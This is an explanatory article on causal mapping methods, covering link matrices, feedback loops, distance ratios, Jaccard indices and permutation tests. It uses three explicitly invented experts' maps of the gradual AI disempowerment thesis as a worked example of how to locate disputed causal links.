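# Measuring how experts' causal maps differ and finding the links they dispute, with AI-driven disempowerment as the case

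## Causal maps and the disagreement about AI and human influence

A causal map is a diagram of one person's beliefs about what causes what. Its concepts are quantities that can rise or fall, such as rents or the population of a city. A link is an arrow from one concept to another, showing that the person thinks the first affects the second. Its sign is plus if the two move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions. Someone who believes that high rents drive people out of a city draws an arrow from rents to population and marks it minus.

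A causal map can contain wrong beliefs and still be useful for most research purposes, since inaccurate beliefs influence what people do just as accurate ones do, as Laukkanen (2012) points out in *Comparative Causal Mapping and CMAP3 Software in Qualitative Studies*. If two people have each mapped the same subject, one can compare the maps to look for where they disagree. This is useful when the arguments are long, as they are in the debate about whether AI will gradually strip people of their influence over the economy, the state and culture. The argument that it will has many steps, and experts could be disagreeing about any one of them.

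### From political elites to managers

Causal mapping began in political science. Axelrod (1976), in *Structure of decision*, introduced cognitive maps, which represent a decision maker's stated beliefs about a particular problem. Coders went through a text, reduced each causal claim to a cause, an effect and the relation between them, and combined the claims into one diagram. They could then work out from the diagram which policy the speaker should prefer, given those beliefs, and compare it with the policy the speaker chose. The book's case studies include the deliberations of a British government committee in 1918, Gouverneur Morris at the American Constitutional Convention, and the Syrian intervention in Jordan in 1970. Jeffrey Hart's chapter on international control of the oceans is titled "Comparative Cognition", so comparing maps was an aim from the start. The book also describes a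 questionnaire method for people whom a researcher can ask directly.

Management researchers took up the idea at almost the same time. A 1977 analysis of the Utrecht Jazz Orchestra by Bougon, Weick and Binkhorst, included in the reading list in Causal Map's *fifty years* (2026), was one of the early studies of how people in an organisation think. Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann later developed their own approach, which Pyrko and Dörfler trace to the psychologist George Kelly's theory of personal constructs. In the version Pyrko and Dörfler describe, a researcher draws a map for each interviewee and then merges the maps. Laukkanen reports that "causal map" has become a more common term than "cognitive map", because people hold many kinds of belief besides causal ones and psychologists now mostly use "cognitive map" for a person's mental picture of physical space.

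Numerical comparison came later. In *Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps*, Langfield-Smith and Wirth (1992) reviewed the research and found few attempts to develop quantitative measures for such maps. They proposed some measures of the difference between two maps, for comparing different people's maps and for tracking how one person's beliefs change over time.

### From diagram to link matrix

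The first step in computing anything from a map is to write it as a table. Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009) demonstrate this with two worked examples in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system*. Every concept gets one row and one column, in the same order. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$, written $a_{ij}$, holds +1 if the map has a plus link from concept $i$ to concept $j$, −1 if the link is minus, and 0 if there is no link. This table is the link matrix, which mathematicians call an adjacency matrix.

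A link from rents to population goes in a different cell of the table than a link from population to rents, and a person may believe in either one without the other. If no concept can affect itself directly, the diagonal stays at zero, and a map with $n$ concepts can have at most $n(n-1)$ links, or 30 for six concepts.

The matrix has no entry for "it depends", although people often want one. John Sterman, who works on system dynamics at MIT, discusses this problem in The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*. A higher price can raise or lower a firm's revenue, depending on how strongly customers react. Instead of arguing over the sign, Sterman advises drawing two routes, one in which price raises the revenue from each unit sold and another in which it lowers the number of units sold. When a sign is hard to choose, the arrow usually combines more than one causal pathway.

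### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A feedback loop is a path of links that leaves a concept and returns to it. The loop is reinforcing if the product of the signs along the path is plus, so a change in any of its concepts comes back to push that concept further the same way. If the product is minus, the loop is balancing, and the returning effect opposes the original change.

Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, illustrated a reinforcing loop with water that collects in a small crack in a rock, freezes and widens the crack, which then collects more water. For a balancing loop, he cited an old argument among economists that if poor people earn more, they will have more children, which will bring their standard of living back to where it was. That argument favoured leaving the economy alone. Other economists saw poverty as a vicious circle in which low living standards, poor health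 and low efficiency at work aggravate one another, which favoured planning. Much of this disagreement about policy was about whether a loop was balancing or reinforcing.

Sterman describes two ways to tell whether a loop is reinforcing or balancing. The quick way is to count the minus signs. An even number (including zero) means the loop is reinforcing, and an odd number means it is balancing. He prefers the slower way, which is to imagine a small rise in one concept and follow its effects round the loop until they get back to that concept. Counting fails if someone has mislabelled a link or miscounted, and following the change step by step makes these mistakes easier to catch.

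### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without AI suddenly seizing power. In their account, AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in most kinds of work, and competition pushes firms and governments to use it. The economy, the state and culture then rely less on human labour and thought. Both this reliance and deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy have helped keep these systems roughly in line with what people want. As the reliance shrinks, people lose both kinds of influence. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively. Losses of influence in one system also spread to the others. For example, a company that grows rich from AI can spend its money on shaping policy.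 In the end, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to secure their own survival.

Most of the support for this claim comes from historical analogy and reasoning about incentives. In politics, for example, governments have needed their citizens for taxes, labour and military service, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need did much to make states responsive. Their evidence includes rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Citizens of these states participate less in politics, and the state can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the military. A government that taxed AI profits might end up in a similar position. Workers would also lose leverage over their employers, since a strike threatens a firm much less when software can do the job.

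Other people have drawn the same scenario differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025)

 contains a flowchart of it. In the pathway that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes, AI capability leads to widespread use, widespread use pushes people out of viable jobs, and people without jobs cannot afford basic needs. This route runs through household income, whereas the political argument runs through the state's dependence on its citizens. Two people can both accept the thesis and still have different maps in mind.

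### Why two probabilities do not locate the dispute

People often answer such questions with a single probability. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. If someone else says 5%, the numbers don't show which causal claim the two people disagree about.

People can give the same probability of disempowerment but disagree about the steps leading to it. For a made-up example, suppose disempowerment requires three steps: AI takes over most work, governments then stop answering to citizens, and nothing later reverses the change. Someone who gives these steps 90%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, reaches about 50% overall. One sceptic accepts the first and third figures but gives the second step only 8%, and reaches about 5%. Another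 gives the first step only 9% but accepts the other two figures, and also reaches about 5%. Someone who gives the steps 70%, 80% and 90% reaches about 50%, like the first person, but disagrees with that person about the first and third steps.

Asking for a probability at every step would help, but it would still treat the argument as a straight line, and the thesis contains feedback. What governments do about AI affects how much work AI takes over, which in turn affects what governments do. A causal map can show this loop, but it leaves out how likely or how strong each link is, at least in the plain form with only plus and minus signs.

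### Three invented experts

The three experts below are invented, and so are their maps. Their maps are small enough to check by hand, and they differ in ways that will put each measure to the test. All three experts use the same six concepts:

- **AI substitution for human work**: how much of the work that people would otherwise do is done by AI.
- **Workers' bargaining power**: how much workers can obtain by threatening to withhold their labour.
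- **State responsiveness to citizens**: how far governments act on what citizens want.
- **Limits on AI deployment**: how tightly rules restrict the use of AI in place of people.
- **Human influence**: how far people can steer the economy, the state and culture.
- **AI reliability**: how consistently AI systems do what their users intend.

Disempowerment, in these terms, is a lasting fall in human influence.

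Expert 1's view is close to the political part of the thesis. She thinks that substituting AI for human labour weakens workers, that governments respond less to citizens whose labour matters less, and that unresponsive governments set fewer limits on AI, which allows more substitution. She also thinks that responsive government sustains human influence and that reliable AI leads to more substitution.

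Expert 2 draws the same six links but changes one sign. In his view, a state that faces large numbers of displaced workers responds to them more, so a fall in bargaining power raises responsiveness.

Expert 3's map has the same loop as Expert 1's and the same link from responsiveness to human influence. It leaves out the link from reliability to substitution, because Expert 3 thinks firms will adopt AI whether or not it is reliable. It also adds direct links to human influence from reliability, bargaining power and substitution. Expert 3 thinks reliable AI helps people get what they want, workers with bargaining power have a say in how things run, and substitution takes decisions away from people.

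| Link | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| AI substitution → bargaining power | − | − | − |
| Bargaining power → state responsiveness | + | − | + |
| State responsiveness → limits on AI | + | + | + |
| Limits on AI → AI substitution | − | − | − |
| State responsiveness → human influence | + | + | + |
| AI reliability → AI substitution | + | + | no link |
| AI reliability → human influence | no link | no link | + |
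| Bargaining power → human influence | no link | no link | + |
| AI substitution → human influence | no link | no link | − |
| Number of links | 6 | 6 | 8 |

As a link matrix, with causes in the rows and effects in the columns, Expert 1's map looks like this:

| | Substitution | Bargaining power | Responsiveness | Limits | Influence | Reliability |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| **Substitution** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
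| **Bargaining power** | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Responsiveness** | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Limits** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Influence** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reliability** | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expert 2's matrix differs in one cell, where the row for bargaining power meets the column for responsiveness: −1 in place of +1.

The sign in that cell determines whether the loop is reinforcing or balancing. In Expert 1's map, a rise in AI substitution lowers bargaining power, which lowers responsiveness, loosens limits and raises substitution further. The signs multiply to plus (− × + × + × −), so the loop is reinforcing. In Expert 2's map, the same rise also lowers bargaining power, but this raises responsiveness, which tightens limits and puts downward pressure on substitution. The signs multiply to minus (− × − × + × −), so the loop is balancing. Expert 3's loop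 is reinforcing, like Expert 1's.

A reinforcing loop can amplify change in either direction. If a government tightened the limits first, Expert 1's loop would lead to less substitution, stronger workers and a more responsive state. Maruyama reports a similar point from the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who stressed that the direction of the initial kick determines the direction of all the changes that follow. So if Expert 1 is a pessimist, it is partly because she believes the first push will be towards disempowerment.

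The disagreement between Experts 1 and 2 over the sign is plausible. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the thesis contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and Expert 2's loop could be one form of the missing feedback. Against such hopes, Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state uses AI-generated wealth to support displaced workers, the workers come to depend on the state, which gains leverage over them. Sterman's advice about ambiguous signs may also apply. Lost bargaining power could make workers easier to ignore and also make their needs more pressing, in which case the two experts might agree on both pathways and differ only over which is stronger.

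### Why the experts need an agreed list of concepts

The matrices line up cell by cell because all three experts use the same concepts. If they didn't, someone would first have to decide which concepts match. Schaffernicht and Groesser compared two business models, one with 8 concepts and the other with 13. They treated "demand" in one as equivalent to "customer orders" in the other, and made a few similar matches. This left 15 distinct concepts, only six of which appeared in both models. Some of the mismatch arose because one model included steps that the other left out.

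Mismatched concept lists also make a zero hard to interpret. Schaffernicht and Groesser note that a link may be absent because the person thinks the cause has no such effect, or because one of the concepts is not in that person's map. An agreed list rules out the second explanation, but a zero can still mean either that the expert rejects the link or that they have never considered it.

Laukkanen describes how a researcher can build the list before or after the experts speak. In interviews, people use their own words and a coder then decides which expressions mean the same thing. This keeps the material rich but makes the result depend on the coder's judgement. With a concept pool, the researcher prepares perhaps 45 to 55 concepts in advance and each participant picks the 10 or 12 that seem most important. Nobody has to interpret synonyms afterwards, but the pool may leave out something a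 participant cares about. The maps also have to stay small, because 12 concepts allow 132 links and asking about each one is slow.

The way experts are questioned also affects the maps they produce. Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, compared asking about one pair of concepts at a time with having participants draw their maps freehand. The pairwise questions produced more elaborate maps, but participants found them harder, less engaging and less representative of their views. If Expert 3 had answered pairwise questions while Experts 1 and 2 drew freehand, the two extra links in Expert 3's total could be partly due to the procedure. The invented experts all follow the same procedure, so the differences between their maps reflect what they believe.

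Experts can use the same label to mean different things. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich while their say in the economy shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. An expert who took "human influence" to mean material security could draw quite different links to it from one who took it to mean control over decisions. The difference between their matrices would look like a causal disagreement, even if they only disagreed about what the term meant. The experts therefore have to agree on definitions as well as names, so each of the six concepts above has a definition.

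## The distance ratio between two maps

If two experts use the same concepts and define them the same way, their link matrices have the same rows and columns, so a researcher can subtract one from the other. The distance ratio is the sum of the differences in all the cells, divided by the largest sum that two maps could have. It is 0 for identical maps and reaches 1 only if both experts draw every possible link and disagree about every sign.

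Langfield-Smith and Wirth proposed the measure in 1992, and Markóczy and Goldberg generalised it in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps* (1995). Comparing maps always takes some judgement, for example about what it means when one person leaves out a concept. To make these judgements explicit, Markóczy and Goldberg included parameters in their formula that the researcher has to set.

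### Adding up the differences

In the simplest case both experts use the same $n$ concepts, no concept affects itself directly, and every link is either plus or minus with no strength attached. The distance ratio between maps $A$ and $B$ is then

$$DR(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}|a_{ij}-b_{ij}|}{2n(n-1)}$$

A cell adds 0 to the numerator if the two experts have the same entry, 1 if only one of them drew the link, and 2 if both drew it with opposite signs. There are $n(n-1)$ cells and each can add at most 2, so the denominator is $2n(n-1)$. The six concepts in the example give 30 cells and a denominator of 60.

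Experts 1 and 2 differ in one cell, where Expert 1 has +1 and Expert 2 has −1. The difference is 2, so the ratio is 2/60, or 0.033. Experts 1 and 3 differ in four cells. Expert 1 has one link that Expert 3 leaves out, and Expert 3 has three that Expert 1 leaves out. Each of these links adds 1, so the ratio is 4/60, or 0.067. Experts 2 and 3 differ in the same four cells and also in the cell where Experts 1 and 2 have opposite signs. That cell adds 2, so the ratio is 6/60, or 0.10.

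Experts 1 and 2 are the closest pair, yet they disagree about whether the loop is balancing or reinforcing, which would make the process run away. Expert 3 agrees with Expert 1 about the loop but is twice as far from her as Expert 2 is, because of unrelated links. If someone used the ratios to decide which experts most needed to talk, Experts 1 and 2 would come last.

A quicker way to compute the sum is $m_A+m_B-2s$, where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the numbers of links in the two maps and $s$ is the number of links that appear in both with the same sign. For Experts 1 and 2 this is 6 + 6 − 10 = 2, and for Experts 2 and 3 it is 6 + 8 − 8 = 6. A link that two experts draw with opposite signs adds as much to the sum as two links that each appear in only one map. This weighting is debatable, and the researcher can change it with one of the parameters.

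### What the parameters decide

The general formula, as Schaffernicht and Groesser restate it, has five parameters.

| Parameter | What it sets | Value for the three experts |
|---|---|:---:|
| α | 1 if no concept can affect itself directly, 0 if concepts can | 1 |
| β | The greatest strength a link can have | 1 |
| ε | 2 if links can be plus or minus, 1 if they can only be plus | 2 |
| δ | Extra difference to add when two links have opposite signs | 0 |
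| γ | How to count concepts that only one expert uses | No effect here |

Write $p_c$ for the number of concepts the maps share, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the numbers found only in $A$ or only in $B$. The denominator is

$$(\varepsilon\beta+\delta)\,p_c^2+\gamma'\left(2p_c(u_A+u_B)+u_A^2+u_B^2\right)-\alpha\left((\varepsilon\beta+\delta)\,p_c+\gamma'(u_A+u_B)\right)$$

where $\gamma'$ is 0 if γ is 0, and 1 otherwise. The first term covers the cells between shared concepts, each of which can differ by as much as $\varepsilon\beta+\delta$. The second covers cells that involve a concept only one expert used, and these can differ by at most 1. The last term takes out the diagonal if concepts cannot affect themselves. For the three experts there are six shared concepts and no others, so the formula gives 72 − 12 = 60, as before.

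The choice of β matters if experts rate the strength of their links. Suppose they could use any strength from 1 to 3, but all cautiously rated every link at 1. The denominator would rise from 60 to 180, and Experts 1 and 2 would be only 0.011 apart, even though they still disagreed about the same sign. If they had all rated every link at 3, the ratio would be back at 0.033. A group that avoids the ends of a scale will therefore appear to agree more than a group that uses all of it.

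A researcher could try to fix the example by raising δ, which gives more weight to opposite signs. The extra weight goes into the denominator as well as the numerator, so Experts 1 and 2 stay exactly 1/30 apart whatever δ is, but their distances to the other experts change. If δ is 2, Experts 1 and 3 are 4/120 apart, which ties with Experts 1 and 2. Above 2, Experts 1 and 3 become the closest pair. The ranking then fits the loops better, but only because the researcher picked a high enough δ, and nothing in the maps indicates what δ should be. The same δ also applies to every opposite sign in the maps, including signs on links that hardly matter.

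### Concepts that only one expert uses

The three experts agreed on their concepts beforehand. In many studies people choose their own, and then γ can change the result more than any belief does. If γ is 0, the researcher leaves out every cell that involves an unshared concept. If γ is 1, such a cell counts as a difference only if the expert who uses the concept drew a link there. If γ is 2, every such cell counts as a difference, whether or not the expert drew a link.

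For example, suppose Expert 1 had never thought about AI reliability, so her map had only the other five concepts. Expert 2's map stays the same, with its one link from reliability to substitution. The five shared concepts give a denominator of 40 and the disputed sign gives a sum of 2, so with γ at 0 the ratio is 0.05. With γ at 1, the extra concept's 10 cells add 10 to the denominator and its one link adds 1 to the sum, so the ratio is 3/50, or 0.06. With γ at 2, all 10 cells count as differences, so the ratio is 12/50, or 0.24.

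Each setting can be justified, depending on why someone left out a concept such as reliability. If she has a quite different idea of what drives the adoption of AI, γ = 2 seems reasonable, but she may simply have stopped drawing after five concepts. A researcher who can ask her is better off doing that than choosing a value for γ. Distance ratios from studies with different values of γ should not be compared.

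### Who thinks like whom

Markóczy developed the method to study managers in five Hungarian companies that Western firms had recently acquired. She wanted to know how much nationality affects beliefs compared with other personal characteristics, so she checked whether managers who shared a characteristic, such as being American, a woman or an engineer, had similar maps of strategic issues. Markóczy recounts in *From demography to cognitive measurements. A personal journey* that personal characteristics had an extremely weak relationship with beliefs. Whether a manager worked in the part of the company that the restructuring favoured mattered far more. *National Culture and Strategic Change in Belief Formation* (2000) reports that this outweighed all other individual characteristics, including nationality.

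Markóczy's mapping method kept finding a strong relationship between beliefs and membership of the favoured area, so it could evidently detect shared beliefs. A crude method is therefore unlikely to explain the weak relationships she also found. Some personal characteristics did have a relationship with beliefs among the 91 managers in *Measuring beliefs* (1997). Management researchers at the time commonly used such characteristics as a substitute for finding out what people believe, but Markóczy argued that these relationships didn't justify doing so.

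She also followed three organisations through a period of strategic change. According to *Consensus formation during strategic change* (2001), agreement grew mainly because more people came to share it, and less because those who already agreed moved closer together. It started in an interest group that stood to benefit from the change, not in the top management team. In *Examining cognitive maps using distance ratios, performance evaluations and fuzzy consistency*, Kumbure (2018) applied several versions of the ratio to 431 maps by students in a decision-making simulation to measure how varied their thinking was.

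For questions like these, the researcher needs a single number per pair of people. A panel of experts on AI could raise similar questions, such as whether economists think like other economists, or whether people at AI companies think like their colleagues. The answers would not show which links the groups disagree about. The subtraction does produce that information, since every nonzero cell is a difference between two experts, but summing the cells discards it.

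Markóczy herself later moved away from causal maps. Each interview took about 90 minutes, and some of the statistical tests took days to run. In their essay *Measuring cognition is not exotic*, Markóczy and Goldberg admit that the analysis was far more tedious than making the maps. They also argue that a map contains nothing deeper than what people report about their own beliefs, and that a good questionnaire can usually collect this more easily.

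That objection is fair if the researcher already knows what to ask. A researcher who suspects that experts disagree about whether governments become more or less responsive when workers are weaker can ask them all that one question. But a researcher who doesn't know where they disagree would have to ask about all 30 possible links between the six concepts. The answers would fill in a link matrix, so the questionnaire would effectively produce a causal map.

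### Why sparse maps always look close

Any two of the three experts' maps are at most 0.10 apart on a scale that runs to 1. These small distances don't show that the experts agree about almost everything, because most of the 30 cells are blank in all three maps, and the ratio counts a cell as agreement when it is blank in both maps being compared.

If two maps on the six concepts have six links each, the sum is largest when they share no link with the same sign. It then equals the total number of links, 12, so the distance ratio can't exceed 12/60, or 0.2. Two experts who share no causal claims about disempowerment could therefore get a ratio that looks like broad agreement.

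Random maps don't do much worse than that. Suppose two people each place six links in the 30 cells at random and toss a coin for every sign. On average 1.2 links will be in the same place in both maps, and 0.6 of those will also have the same sign. The expected sum is 12 − 1.2 = 10.8, and the expected ratio is 0.18. In general, if each map contains a share $d$ of the possible links, the ratio can be at most $d$, and random maps have an average ratio of

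$$d-\frac{d^2}{2}$$

If each map had half of the possible links, the maximum ratio would be 0.5 and the average for random maps would be 0.375. If both people included every possible link but chose the signs at random, the ratio would average 0.5. A ratio close to 1 would require them to give opposite signs to nearly every possible link.

The problem grows with the list of concepts, because the number of cells rises with the square of the number of concepts and few people will add links that fast. With 12 concepts and 132 possible links, as in Laukkanen's concept-pool method, two maps of 20 links each can be at most 0.15 apart. Adding concepts that nobody links to anything even reduces the measured distance between people. If the three experts' list had four more concepts that none of them used, the denominator would go from 60 to 180, and every distance in the example would fall by two thirds.

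When maps have more links, both the highest possible ratio and the ratio expected by chance are higher. Hodgkinson and colleagues got more elaborate maps from pairwise questions than from freehand drawing. A study that uses pairwise questions could therefore report larger distances than one that uses freehand drawing, even if the participants in both disagree equally.

One remedy is to compare each ratio with the average for random maps of the same sizes. All three pairs of experts are much closer than that average. Experts 1 and 2 are 0.033 apart, while random maps would average 0.18. Experts 1 and 3 are 0.067 apart and Experts 2 and 3 are 0.10 apart, while random maps with six and eight links would average about 0.21.

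But random maps are an easy standard to beat, because nobody who has thought about the subject would decide at random whether to draw an arrow from human influence to AI reliability. A more demanding baseline would use only the nine links that at least one of the three experts drew. If two people each picked six of these at random and agreed on all the signs, they would have four links in common on average and be 0.067 apart, which is the distance between Experts 1 and 3. By this baseline, Experts 1 and 3 agree no more than two people choosing at random from links they know are plausible. A researcher who reports a chance value should therefore also explain which links the random maps could include.

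### Measures based on shared links

Another remedy is to leave out the cells that are blank in both maps, as the Jaccard index does. The index is the number of links that two maps share divided by the number of links found in at least one of them. Unlike the distance ratio, it is higher when maps are more alike, with 1 for identical sets of links and 0 for maps with no links in common. Concepts that nobody uses don't affect it.

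The plain form of the index does not account for signs. A stricter version counts a link as shared only if it has the same sign in both maps, and counts a plus link and a minus link in the same place as two different links. The results for the three experts are as follows.

| Pair | Distance ratio | Chance value of the ratio | Jaccard, without signs | Jaccard, with signs |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
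| Experts 1 and 2 | 0.033 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Experts 1 and 3 | 0.067 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

If signs are ignored, Experts 1 and 2 look identical, which is a worse result than the distance ratio gives. If signs are counted, they share five of seven links. That better reflects how much they disagree, but they are still the closest pair. Leaving out the blank cells corrects the scale of the numbers. It doesn't account for the fact that one of the six links determines whether Expert 1's loop is reinforcing or balancing.

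The closeness method is similar. As Schaffernicht and Groesser describe it, both maps are combined into a reference network of every link in either one, and the number of links in each map is divided by the number in the reference network. For Experts 1 and 3, the reference network has nine links, so the scores are 6/9 and 8/9. This calculation has a serious flaw. A score of 0 is supposed to mean that the maps are completely different, but two maps with six links each and none in common both score 0.5, because their reference network has 12 links. Schaffernicht and Groesser also try a variant that avoids this problem, dividing the number of shared links by the number of links in each map. Experts 1 and 3 share five links, which is 83% of Expert 1's links and 63% of Expert 3's.

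### The same two models, close and far apart

The two business models that Schaffernicht and Groesser compared show how much the choice of measure matters. Both describe how a lack of capacity limits a company's growth. The smaller one, a general pattern known as "growth and underinvestment", has 11 links. The larger one, a market growth model by Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, has 17. Six of the 15 concepts appear in both models, but only three links do.

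Schaffernicht and Groesser counted each link that appeared in only one of the two models as a difference, and found 22. They calculated a distance ratio of 10.84% and concluded that the models were very similar, which matched their first impression. Judged by shared links, however, the models have little in common, since the three links they share are only 27% of the links in the smaller model and 18% of those in the larger one.

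Compared with the reference network, the models scored 46% and 71%. Schaffernicht and Groesser count 24 links in that network, but the models have 11 and 17 links with three in common, which makes 25, so the scores should be 44% and 68%. The Jaccard index for the two models is 3/25, or 12%. Depending on the measure, the same two models are about 90% alike or 12% alike.

Schaffernicht and Groesser explain the gap by noting that the distance ratio takes concepts, links and signs into account, while the closeness method uses only links. They conclude that the distance ratio is the better choice when signs and differences between concepts matter. Signs can't explain the gap here, because all three shared links have the same sign in both models. Much more of it comes from the blank cells, since 185 of the 210 possible links among the fifteen concepts appear in neither model. If the two models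 had shared no links, there would have been 28 differences, so the 22 that Schaffernicht and Groesser found are 79% of the maximum for these numbers of links.

Whether blank cells should count as agreement depends on how the researcher collected the maps. Two experts who both considered a link and rejected it agree about that link, but the Jaccard index leaves their agreement out. If neither expert thought about the link, there is no agreement to count. With pairwise questions, every blank is an answer, so the distance ratio is easier to defend. With freehand drawings or interviews, a blank often means only that the link didn't come up, so an index of shared links seems safer.

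A low score on shared links can also mislead, because every extra step that the larger business model spells out replaces one link with two. Schaffernicht and Groesser regard the two models as nearly the same because both contain the same four feedback loops. Their later paper, *The SEXTANT software* (2014), introduces software for such comparisons and notes that critics have faulted both the distance ratio and the closeness method for leaving out essential features of dynamic situations.

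Computer scientists have a similar problem when they check the causal graphs that algorithms infer from data. They usually count the links that differ. *Separation-Based Distance Measures for Causal Graphs* (Wahl and Runge, 2025) proposes instead comparing what the graphs imply about which variables stop being related once others are held fixed. Two graphs can differ in several links and still have mostly the same implications, or differ in one link and have quite different ones. The paper's distances are for graphs without feedback loops, so they can't be applied to the three experts' maps without changes.

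### Testing differences among many experts

A researcher with a larger panel may want to know whether two groups of experts think differently. Suppose four economists and four AI researchers each draw a map. They form 28 pairs, 12 within the same group and 16 across groups. If the average distance between two experts' maps is larger across groups than within them, the groups may have different beliefs, or the difference may be due to chance.

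The usual significance tests assume that the measurements are independent, but distances between pairs of maps are not. Each expert is in 7 of the 28 pairs, so if one economist has a very unusual map, all 7 of those distances will be large because of one person. Treating the pairs as independent is a worse mistake in a larger study. Markóczy's 91 managers form 4,095 pairs, and a researcher who counted each pair as a separate observation would be far too confident in the result.

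A permutation test avoids this. The researcher keeps the maps and distances fixed and reassigns the labels "economist" and "AI researcher". There are 35 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four. For each division, the researcher calculates how much larger the average distance is between the groups than within them. If the real division has the largest gap, the chance of this happening with meaningless labels is 1 in 35, or about 0.03. The eccentric economist's distances are included in all 35 calculations, so they can't make the result look more certain than it is.

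Small panels limit what such a test can establish. Three economists and three AI researchers can be divided into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 whatever their maps look like.

The quadratic assignment procedure (QAP) applies the same idea to characteristics that are not simple groups. For example, a researcher can use it to test whether experts with similar forecasts also have similar maps. One table holds the distances between the experts' maps, and a second holds the differences between their forecasts. The researcher calculates the correlation between the tables, then shuffles the experts' names in one of them many times and checks how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one. Each shuffle moves a person's row and column together, because shuffling individual cells would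 break up the sets of distances that belong to one person and bring back the original problem.

A significant result doesn't always mean that the groups hold conflicting beliefs. If the economists each drew six links and the AI researchers drew the same six plus six more, the test would show a clear difference even though the AI researchers accepted every causal claim the economists made. It is worth checking whether the groups differ in the number of links before looking for a disagreement about causes.

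A researcher can also use QAP to test whether two particular maps are more alike than chance. This time the researcher shuffles the concepts in one of the maps. The six concepts have 720 possible orders, and each order keeps the shape of the map but attaches different concepts to it. For Experts 1 and 2, only the original order gives a distance as small as 0.033, so the probability of getting a distance that small by chance is 1 in 720, or about 0.001. Their maps are clearly more alike than chance would produce, but two maps can have a highly significant resemblance and still disagree about the one sign that determines whether the process runs away.

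### The noise floor

People don't draw exactly the same map twice. They forget a link, think of a new one, or interpret a concept a little differently. To find out how much of the distance between two experts is such noise, a researcher can ask each expert to redraw their map after a few weeks and calculate the distance between the two versions. The average of these distances is a noise floor. If the distance between two experts' maps is no larger than the noise floor, the ratio is not evidence that they disagree.

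Suppose Expert 1 draws her map a second time, forgets the link from reliability to substitution, and adds a direct link from substitution to human influence. Her two maps differ in two cells, so the distance ratio between them is 2/60, or 0.033. The ratio between her first map and Expert 2's is the same. Someone judging by the ratio alone would have to dismiss the experts' disagreement about the loop as noise.

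The timing of the second map is a compromise. After a few days, the experts may remember what they drew and repeat it, which makes the floor too low. After six months, they may have changed their minds, especially about AI, which makes the floor too high. If a coder derives the maps from interviews, some of the noise comes from the coder. Comparing those maps with a second coder's maps from the same transcripts can show how much.

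Repeated maps are more useful if the researcher also looks at individual cells. Expert 1 may add and drop minor links each time but mark the link from bargaining power to state responsiveness as plus both times, while Expert 2 marks it as minus both times. The total distance between their maps could then be no larger than the noise floor, even though they consistently disagree about the sign of that link.

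## Density and centrality

Density and centrality describe one map at a time, whereas the distance ratio compares two maps cell by cell. A researcher can then compare people's density and centrality scores, even if they chose quite different concepts. Researchers usually treat these scores as evidence of how complicated a person thinks a subject is and which parts they think matter.

### Density, drivers and receivers

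Density is the number of links in a map divided by the number possible. For $m$ links among $n$ concepts it is

$$D=\frac{m}{n(n-1)}$$

or $m/n^2$ if concepts can affect themselves. It is the same quantity as the share $d$ that limits the distance ratio between sparse maps. Vasslides and Jensen (2016), in *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in support of integrated ecosystem assessments*, take a dense map to mean that the person sees many possible ways of influencing things.

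Experts 1 and 2 each have a density of 6/30, or 0.20, and Expert 3 has 8/30, or 0.27. Expert 3 sees more ways to affect human influence, so the usual reading is correct here. But density doesn't reflect the disagreement between Experts 1 and 2 about whether the loop is reinforcing or balancing.

The other scores start from the number of links that leave or enter each concept. The out-degree of concept $i$ is the sum of its row in the link matrix, and its in-degree is the sum of its column, in both cases without the signs:

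$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j|a_{ij}|\qquad \text{in}_i=\sum_j|a_{ji}|$$

If experts rate the strength of their links, the same formulas add up strengths, so a concept with one strong link can score higher than a concept with two weak ones.

A concept with outgoing links but no incoming ones is a driver, which many papers call a transmitter. A receiver has only incoming links, and an ordinary concept has both. Özesmi's *Ecosystems in the Mind* explains how researchers interpret the counts, largely following *The Analysis of Cause Maps* by Eden, Ackermann and Cropper (1992). Many receivers suggest that the person has considered many outcomes. Many drivers suggest either that the person sees the system as controlled from above or that they haven't worked out their causal arguments very far. Eden and his co-authors doubted that there could be a general way to analyse such maps, because the meaning of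 a result depends on the purpose of the research and the theory behind the map.

Some researchers divide the number of receivers by the number of drivers and call the result complexity. All three experts' maps have one driver (AI reliability) and one receiver (human influence), so they all score 1. A driver is often just a factor whose causes the expert left out, so adding one link to a small map can change the score greatly. If Expert 1 added a link because she decided that limits on deployment push companies to make AI more reliable, her map would have no drivers and the ratio would be undefined.

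### Which concepts are central

The simplest centrality score is degree centrality, the sum of a concept's in-degree and out-degree. It measures how much of the map directly involves that concept.

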